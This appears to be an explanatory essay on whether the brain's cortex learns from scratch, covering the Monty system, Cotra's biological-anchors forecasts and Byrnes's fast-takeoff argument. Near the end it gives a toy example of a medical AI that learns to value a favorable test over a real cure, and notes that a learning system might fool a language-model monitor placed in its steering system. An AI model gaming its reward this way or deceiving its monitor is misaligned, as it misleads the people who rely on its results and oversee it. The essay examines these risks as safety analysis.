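| Familiar rotations, noisy sensors | 95.1% | 3° |
| New rotations | 93.0% | 4.5° |
| New rotations, noisy sensors | 88.1% | 6° |
| The same, with every object colored blue | 73.1% | 7° |

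Random guessing would give 1.3%. The last row is perhaps the most interesting, because image classifiers tend to rely too much on texture, whereas Monty recognized most objects by shape alone. The noise, new rotations and changed colors were all absent during learning.

The test was easy in other ways. Each object appeared alone in a simulator, and Monty only had to choose among objects it had already learned. When Monty selected a point to look at, the simulator moved the camera there instantly, which no robot arm could do. The mug-or-can method also helped only slightly in a version that already moved along the surface like a finger, raising accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4% and cutting the typical number of steps from 30 to 28.

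Leadholm and colleagues say that Monty learns faster than deep networks, with less computation and without losing what it learned earlier. They compared it with vision transformers, including one pretrained on 14 million images. They adapted each transformer to the task using 14 pictures of each of 77 objects, or 1,078 in total. This is a reasonable test of learning from few examples, but the transformers had to identify each object from a single picture, while Monty could move its sensor to observe more.

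It's also unclear how much of Monty's ability comes from ideas about the cortex. Its designers supplied the coordinate system, the measurements of curvature and the rule for choosing where to look. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that roboticists had already treated recognizing an object as finding one's position on it, and that Monty isn't meant to be biologically realistic in detail. Monty's scores show that three-dimensional coordinates are a useful inductive bias for handling objects, but they don't show whether cortical columns have such coordinates.

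By April 2026 Monty was still at an early stage. The Thousand Brains Project's *2026/04* (2026) reviews the first quarter and lists a working prototype of a link to a physics simulator, better modelling of objects made of parts, and a finished code collection for an ultrasound project. It presents these as research and engineering steps and gives no test scores that would allow a comparison with leading AI systems.

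### The bitter lesson

Simple, general methods that use a lot of computing and data have repeatedly outperformed AI systems with carefully designed details, whether or not those details came from the brain. The AI researcher Rich Sutton named this pattern the "bitter lesson" in 2019. According to the Asterisk essay, many AI researchers had accepted the lesson by about 2020, partly because transformer-based language models kept improving as they grew. The essay adds that the transformer's design draws little on the brain.

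Smith and colleagues count their own results as further support. They think the computing and data available for training matter most, as long as the model is "sensibly designed". Their two requirements for a sensible design are unrelated to the cortex: the model must be able to represent complicated functions, and training signals must pass through it reliably.

Recent systems strengthen the case. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether an AI system can work out how unfamiliar interactive environments operate. Humans can solve all of them, but the best of the leading models scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that connects a model to the environments. It scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own methods of managing the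 model's working memory. The 62.7% score is the fair one for comparing models.

The length of task that AI systems can complete has grown too. METR, a research organization, estimates how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. The estimate for GPT-4, released in 2023, was about three and a half minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives an estimate of 16 hours or more for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, though METR considers its current tasks unreliable for measuring anything above 16 hours. The measure does not cover physical work.

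These results have made some of Zador's 2019 claims out of date. He said that artificial networks could not approach a four-year-old in language, reasoning or common sense. This is no longer true of language and reasoning, since no four-year-old could do a day of a skilled programmer's work. Common sense is harder to judge, because a system can do well on long written tasks and still make mistakes that a child wouldn't. Zador also doubted that just scaling up the methods of the time would match even an animal's intelligence. Scaling has taken language models much further than his doubt suggested, though engineers have also changed how they train them.

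Zador also wrote that nobody could build a machine capable of building a nest, stalking prey or loading a dishwasher. This claim has held up better. Leadholm and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that human-like skill in sensing and moving was still out of reach, despite recent advances in robots that start from models trained on internet data. They have an interest in saying so because they are building an alternative. A robot could also load a dishwasher without human-like skill, but success on written tests is no evidence that a machine can do physical tasks. Zador quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that perception and movement evolved over a billion years, while abstract thought is recent and only seems hard. The uneven progress since 2019 is roughly what Moravec would have predicted.

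The bitter lesson doesn't refute Byrnes's view of the cortex. He also thinks a fairly simple, general learner can acquire quantum mechanics without special-purpose tricks, and the success of large general networks, if anything, counts in favor of that part of his view. But it is a problem for the claim that engineers have to get the learner from the brain. If several quite different architectures can learn to see equally well, the cortex's may be only one of many that would work.

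### Learning from less, and continuing to learn

The usual reply to the bitter lesson is that people learn from much less data. Leadholm and colleagues note that language models train on orders of magnitude more words than any child hears. A model with ample data may therefore perform as well as a person without learning as a person does. This difference matters where data are hard to collect, as they are for robots, which must gather experience in the physical world or in a simulator.

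People also keep learning throughout life, and the Asterisk essay says that no current AI system can do this fully, because its store of knowledge is fixed once training ends. Giving it new examples and continuing to train can damage what it already knows, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A unit with two weights is enough to show it:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose the first task is to output 1 when both inputs are 1. If both weights start at zero, training raises them equally until each is 0.5. The second task is to output 0 when only the first input is 1. The unit initially outputs 0.5, so training lowers w₁ to 0 but doesn't change w₂, because the second input is 0. The unit then outputs 0.5 instead of 1 on the first task. Weights of 0 and 1 would have handled both tasks, and training on the two in alternation would have found them.

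Mixing old examples with new ones therefore reduces forgetting, and here AI researchers did borrow from the brain. The hippocampus replays past experience, and DeepMind's 2013 Atari-playing system used a similar replay, along with a learning rule that resembles the responses of some dopamine neurons. Monty instead changes only a small part of its stored models at a time, so learning about a mug need not disturb its model of a fork.

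LeCun and Byrnes both expect AGI to come from something other than large language models. According to the Asterisk essay, Byrnes expects a system that continuously updates a model of the world and uses it to predict the results of possible actions, and LeCun's proposal has much in common with this. Many other researchers think a large enough language model might already contain enough knowledge not to need further learning, and might predict well enough without a separate world model. GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 gives their view some support, because a system that can work out an unfamiliar environment during a test can adapt to some new situations even if its weights never change again.

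### Whether pretraining corresponds to evolution or childhood

Engineers usually train a large model in stages. The first and longest, called pretraining, uses a lot of general data, and later stages adapt the model to particular tasks. When people compare the few examples a child learns from with the billions used to train a model, they need to decide whether pretraining corresponds to the child's own learning or to the evolution before it.

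Pretraining resembles evolution in providing a head start. Every copy of a pretrained model begins with the same weights, somewhat as every member of a species begins with much the same genome. The model can then learn new tasks quickly. After pretraining, ViT-Huge averaged 77.6% accuracy on 19 varied image tasks with only 1,000 training examples for each. If we treat pretraining like evolution, a pretrained model learning a new task is like a child learning one, and the difference in the data they need is much smaller than it first appears.

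But pretraining sets the weights directly, whereas evolution has to work through the genome. ViT-Huge has 632 million weights. At 16 bits each, they take up

632,000,000 × 16 ≈ 10¹⁰ bits

or more than one and a half times the capacity of the entire human genome. By 2026 standards, ViT-Huge is a small model. Pretraining can also store information that no genome could have anticipated, such as the rules of tennis or the plot of a novel. People learn such things during their lives, so this part of pretraining is more like childhood and school.

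Pretraining a language model differs from a human childhood. The model receives text that people wrote, mostly in an order it doesn't control, whereas a child decides where to look and what to pick up, and the brainstem and hypothalamus supply rewards for doing so. Even if Byrnes is right that the cortex begins with random weights, some other parts of the child's brain do not.

So pretraining does part of what evolution does and part of what experience does. An engineer could estimate the share of each by measuring how much of a pretrained model's advantage survives when a genome-sized description has to generate its weights. The part that survives could in principle have come from evolution, and the rest would have to come from experience. Shuvaev and colleagues ran a small test of this kind with house numbers, and the compressed weights helped as much as the full set. Training on artificial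 retinal waves more closely matches what happens before birth, because a short program can generate the data.

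## What the answer changes for AI forecasts and AI safety

Forecasters have used the human brain to estimate how much computing it would take to train an AI system as capable as a person. If the cortex starts from random weights, training might need only as much computing as a brain does in one childhood. If the cortex depends on weights that evolution found, engineers might have to repeat much of evolution's search. The answer also matters for safety, because engineers can't attach a motive to a concept that a system hasn't yet learned.

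### From one lifetime to all of evolution

According to the Astral Codex Ten review *Biological Anchors*, the foundation Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra in 2020 when human-level AI would arrive. Cotra made several estimates of the computing needed for training, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), and compared them with the amount that developers would be able to afford each year.

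Her lifetime estimate is the computing a human brain does from birth to age 32, according to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*. Thirty-two years is about 10⁹ seconds. Nobody knows how many operations per second a brain's activity is worth, but 10¹⁵ is near the middle of the usual range, and gives

10⁹ × 10¹⁵ = 10²⁴ FLOP

Her evolution estimate covers every nervous system since the first animals with neurons. She took that period as about 10¹⁶ seconds and the combined computing of all the animals alive at one time as about 10²⁵ FLOP per second, so the total is

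10¹⁶ × 10²⁵ = 10⁴¹ FLOP

The evolution estimate is 10¹⁷ times the lifetime estimate. The lifetime estimate assumes that engineers can reproduce whatever the brain inherits with almost no computation, and that learning supplies the rest. This would be reasonable if the cortex inherits only a simple learning rule and an architecture that engineers can copy from published anatomy. The evolution estimate assumes that the inherited part is essential and that engineers can find it only by repeating evolution's whole search. Cotra treated it as an upper limit. Even if Zador is right about how much animals inherit, engineers can study finished brains instead of starting the search again.

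Cotra also based an estimate on the size of the genome. CeSIA, a French AI safety organization, explains that this estimate assumes the system needs as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes, and that training works much like evolution. The human genome holds about 750 million bytes, not far above the number of weights in ViT-Huge. But in evolution, the only feedback on a genome is how an animal's life turns out, so adjusting even this many numbers could take a vast amount of computing.

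The evolution estimate is especially uncertain. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* proposes lowering it to 1.79 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. Other critics think the original estimate is too low, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, because it counts the animals' neurons but not their environment. With either change, it would still be far above the lifetime estimate.

### How the forecast has aged

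Cotra's report put the most likely date for human-level AI in the 2050s. By 2022 she had moved her own estimate to 2040. Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which accounted for AI speeding up AI research, moved the median from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox put newer data into Davidson's model and got 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026).

Cotra's biggest error was to underestimate how quickly algorithms would improve, a question unrelated to brains. Her main evidence came from image classifiers, which by 2019 could match AlexNet's 2012 performance with one forty-fourth of the computing. She expected algorithms for human-level AI to improve more slowly, and assumed that a given amount of computing would become about 1.3 times as useful each year, but the actual figure was about 3. Combined with the growth in computing itself, this meant that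 effective computing grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

The growth rate determines how many years the dispute over inherited structure is worth. To cover a gap of 10¹⁷ takes

17 ÷ log₁₀(3.6) ≈ 31 years

at the rate Cotra expected, and

17 ÷ log₁₀(10.7) ≈ 17 years

at the actual rate. Neither rate could really continue that long, since developers would run out of money and electricity. But the calculation shows that someone who knew everything about the future of computing could still be wrong by decades about AGI if they were wrong about what the brain inherits.

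The dispute had little effect on Cotra's headline date. She gave 65% of the weight to three other estimates, based on the brain's processing power and on how artificial networks improve with more data. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* notes that keeping only the most plausible middle estimate would hardly have changed the result, because the highest and lowest estimates roughly cancel out.

GPT-4's training, mostly in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the lifetime estimate above. GPT-4 was not AGI, so a lifetime's worth of computing is not enough with just any algorithm. This could mean that evolution's contribution takes a lot of computing to replace, or that engineers have been using the wrong algorithm.

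### A small team with the cortical algorithm

Byrnes draws the second conclusion in *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025). He argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has yet discovered, and that the human cortex proves this core exists. Humans invented farming, computers and rockets with the same unmodified brain design. Neuroscientists have proposed dozens of theories of what the cortex's six layers do, but the theories conflict, and none has led to a program that can do what a cortex does.

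He expects that researchers who discovered the algorithm could train a human-level system from random weights on roughly one gaming graphics card. He guesses that training would take 2 × 10²² FLOP, a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-4 and a fiftieth of the lifetime estimate above. Tens of thousands of groups around the world could afford that much computing, so governments could not control the technology by watching large data centers.

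Byrnes also expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research, spread over at most two years, between the first version that can do something impressive and artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every field. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. It took a lot of work to get AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human and then very little to get it far beyond. Language models reach useful abilities sooner because they imitate human text, but he thinks this also limits them to about what people already know. Once a brain-like system matched a person, engineers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies that share what they learn. If they got stuck, they could look for missing tricks in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

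In the usual story of a sudden "foom", an AI system repeatedly improves its own design. Byrnes thinks this is possible but not necessary for his argument, since people would already have done the difficult part. He tentatively expects the new kind of AI in 5 to 25 years. He also expects it to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous, so safety researchers would have to prepare while it still seemed irrelevant.

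His argument depends more on the cortical algorithm being simple than on the starting weights being random, since a small team would be unlikely to work out thousands of different learning rules. It also depends on his belief that language models will never become ASI, which he states but doesn't defend. The progress of language models since he wrote, including GPT-6 Astra's results in unfamiliar environments, makes that belief harder to maintain but doesn't refute it.

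### Why progress might be slower

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that an inefficient version of the algorithm would come first. If it needed 1,000 times as much computing as a brain does in a lifetime, that would be 10²⁷ FLOP by the estimate above, far too much for a gaming card but perhaps not for a large company. Greenblatt expects someone with a big cluster of computers to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on one card. The world would then have some warning, and governments could monitor the data centers involved.

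Greenblatt also disputed the comparison with games. Programs took many years to go from weak to superhuman play in chess and Go, and he estimates that even AlphaZero would need 30 to 300 times as much computing to play far better than the best human as to match a skilled player. Developers could also combine the new algorithm with imitation of human text, which would make it useful earlier and at a lower level of ability. Byrnes doubts that imitation would help. If Alice doesn't understand something Bob says, she asks what he means, and Byrnes thinks a module that made her repeat Bob's words would only interfere with her learning. Greenblatt answered that people do learn a great deal from other people's behavior, whatever one calls the process.

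Another commenter argued that the brain's algorithm probably consists of many improvements that were each useful alone, because natural selection keeps a change only if it helps at the time. If there are 20, researchers who find a few might have a weak AGI and still need years to find the rest. Byrnes replied that a partial version could work and still attract little notice, because language models would do the same things better. Someone else pointed out that researchers need not discover the parts in the order evolution added them, so their version may not work at all until they have the last part, just as a steam engine copied piece by piece may not move until it is complete.

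Memory may also be a problem. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, so at one byte per synapse a comparable network would need 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the 32 gigabytes on a leading gaming card. Even a network with a hundredth as many weights, at two bits each, would need 250 gigabytes. The objection holds only if a useful copy needs a weight for every synapse or for a fair share of them, and nobody knows whether it does. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-center chips in practice, which could hold the 250-gigabyte network but not the 100-terabyte one.

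### A brain also needs something to learn from

Several readers of *Foom & Doom 1* said that the right algorithm would do nothing interesting without the right experience. One of them argued that a human brain needs 5 to 15 years of training, with a lot of help from adults, before it can reason well or invent anything. Bright children can do without school, but they still grow up with language, books and human company, and he knew of no brilliant person who had grown up without human company. This also weakens Byrnes's dismissal of existing theories of the cortex, because a simulation based on a correct theory might still fail if it lacked the kind of experience a child gets.

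Byrnes accepted part of this and reworded his post to say that a correct theory *could* be turned into a capable simulation. But he doesn't think the training environment would be hard to provide. His minimal version combines existing virtual worlds, where the system can move around and stack blocks, with free access to the internet, especially YouTube. He also cites Nicaraguan Sign Language, which children created without exposure to a grammatical language.

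That example shows that a group of children can invent a grammar, but not that they could invent science in one lifetime. Another commenter argued that a few modern humans among chimpanzees could not quickly have built modern society, because its knowledge took many people about 300,000 years to accumulate. If so, the lifetime estimate leaves out another large input besides evolution, namely the thinking of everyone who contributed to the culture a child learns from.

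An AI system wouldn't have to repeat that work, because much of human culture is already online, so the need for a culture doesn't rule out cheap training. That need is a better argument against AI rising very rapidly to far beyond human ability. At that level there would be no existing knowledge to absorb, and the system would have to do its own experiments. Some experiments, such as growing crops or testing drugs, take time however fast the system thinks. Byrnes agrees that an ASI would not know things it had no way to find out, but he imagines it running hundreds of thousands of experiments at once.

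### Motives for a system that has to learn its concepts

Byrnes thinks the most important safety question is whether an AGI is trying to do something its designers didn't intend. They might, for example, want it to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, he points out that a system that learns from scratch has no concept of Alzheimer's when training begins. Later the concept will be somewhere in a huge store of unlabeled information, and the designers can't know in advance which units will represent it. The genome has the same problem, so neither the designers nor the genome can specify in advance that the system should want whatever a particular cell or unit represents.

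On this account, brains get their motives indirectly. The Steering Subsystem can detect a few things without learning, such as a sweet taste or an injury. It sends reward signals to the parts that learn, which come to value whatever predicts reward. For example, a child who likes sugar will learn to want cake, although no gene encodes the concept of cake.

A small example shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a medical AI judges a plan by adding up the value of two results:

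value = w₁ × (patient is cured) + w₂ × (test reports a cure)

A cure and a favorable test each count as 1 if they happen and 0 if they don't, with weights w₁ on the cure and w₂ on the test. The system gets a reward of 1 whenever the test reports a cure. If both weights start at zero and the test is always right during training, each weight rises to 0.5. The system then places some value on a favorable test even without a cure. If it later produces such a result and gets the full reward, further training will push w₁ toward 0 and w₂ toward 1, and the system will end up valuing only the test result. More training makes the problem worse because a favorable test earns the same reward with or without a cure.

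Developers could instead wait until the system has learned the concept, find it by examining the network, and attach the motive then. Byrnes supports research on understanding trained networks but warns against depending on it. Some of what a system learns may be as hard to describe as a good salesperson's instincts, and there may be millions of entries to examine. A brain-like AGI would also keep changing as it learned, so its developers would have to stop it repeatedly to re-examine it, while a less careful competitor left its systems running.

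A reader of *Foom & Doom 1* suggested putting a language model in the steering system. The model would already have concepts such as human extinction, and could be used to check whether a plan risked causing it. Evolution had nothing comparable to work with. But the reader also warned that the learning part might learn to fool the language model, as people do when they get a chatbot to break its rules.

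Engineers face much of this problem whether or not Byrnes is right about the cortex, because artificial networks usually start from random weights too. The neuroscience is more useful for judging whether evolution found a solution worth copying. The research on face patches found little sign of inherited detectors that motives could connect to. If the cortex does learn from scratch, people who care about others must have come to care with the help of fairly crude inherited signals. Engineers could then hope to get the same result by copying those signals, though people with much the same steering system can also grow up cruel.

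### If people's values are partly heritable

Twin studies provide an apparent objection. They compare identical twins, who share nearly all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary between people. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that goes with genetic differences, is

heritability = 2 × (correlation in identical twins − correlation in fraternal twins)

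If identical twins' scores on some measure of values had a correlation of 0.5 and fraternal twins' scores a correlation of 0.3, heritability would be 2 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.4, or 40%. Many attitudes and personality traits seem to be partly heritable, which looks odd if genes can't refer to the concepts that such values are about.

On Byrnes's account, heritable motives can come from the Steering Subsystem instead of the cortex. Suppose one child's brainstem gives a strong reward for other people's approval and another's gives a weak one. The first child may grow up to value tradition more, although neither inherited a concept of tradition. Genes can also affect the cortex's learning rates, and so how readily a person changes their mind.

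Twin studies therefore don't refute learning from scratch. They measure which differences between people go with differences in their genes, not how the genes produce them. They would seriously challenge Byrnes's view only if some heritable value were too specific to result from differences in rewards and learning rates. The heritability of values is mildly encouraging for engineers, because it suggests that changing a few inherited settings can shift what a learner comes to care about. Engineers would still have to find out which settings would make an AI system kind.

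### Whether to publish how the cortex learns

Byrnes wishes everyone would stop trying to work out the details of the cortex's learning algorithms until safety research has made much more progress. He thinks these details would help a great deal in making AI powerful but very little in making it safe, so he writes mainly about the reward signals and the steering system.

There is a good case for some exceptions. To predict what a reward signal will teach, a safety researcher has to know something about the learning rule that responds to it. In the medical example, the result depends on whether the rule assigns credit to the cure, the test or both, and on whether learning continues after the system is in use. Byrnes himself discusses some aspects of the learning algorithms where they are necessary to his argument. A researcher could often describe such general properties without publishing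 a design efficient enough to build.

Secrecy also makes the fast-takeoff argument harder to check. Byrnes bases his estimate of the computing needed largely on his opinions about what the brain computes. Two commenters wondered whether he was withholding his reasons because they would be dangerous to share. If so, he may be right to withhold them, but other people have less reason to accept his numbers.

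He doesn't expect governments to stop this research. The work that worries him is small experiments that researchers publish freely online. He notes that when the US restricted exports of an algorithm, it spread anyway, and courts later struck down the restrictions. That leaves individual researchers to decide what to publish. Someone who found the missing part of a simple and powerful cortical algorithm would have a strong reason not to publish it, but most findings about how V1 develops would give an AI developer little immediate help.
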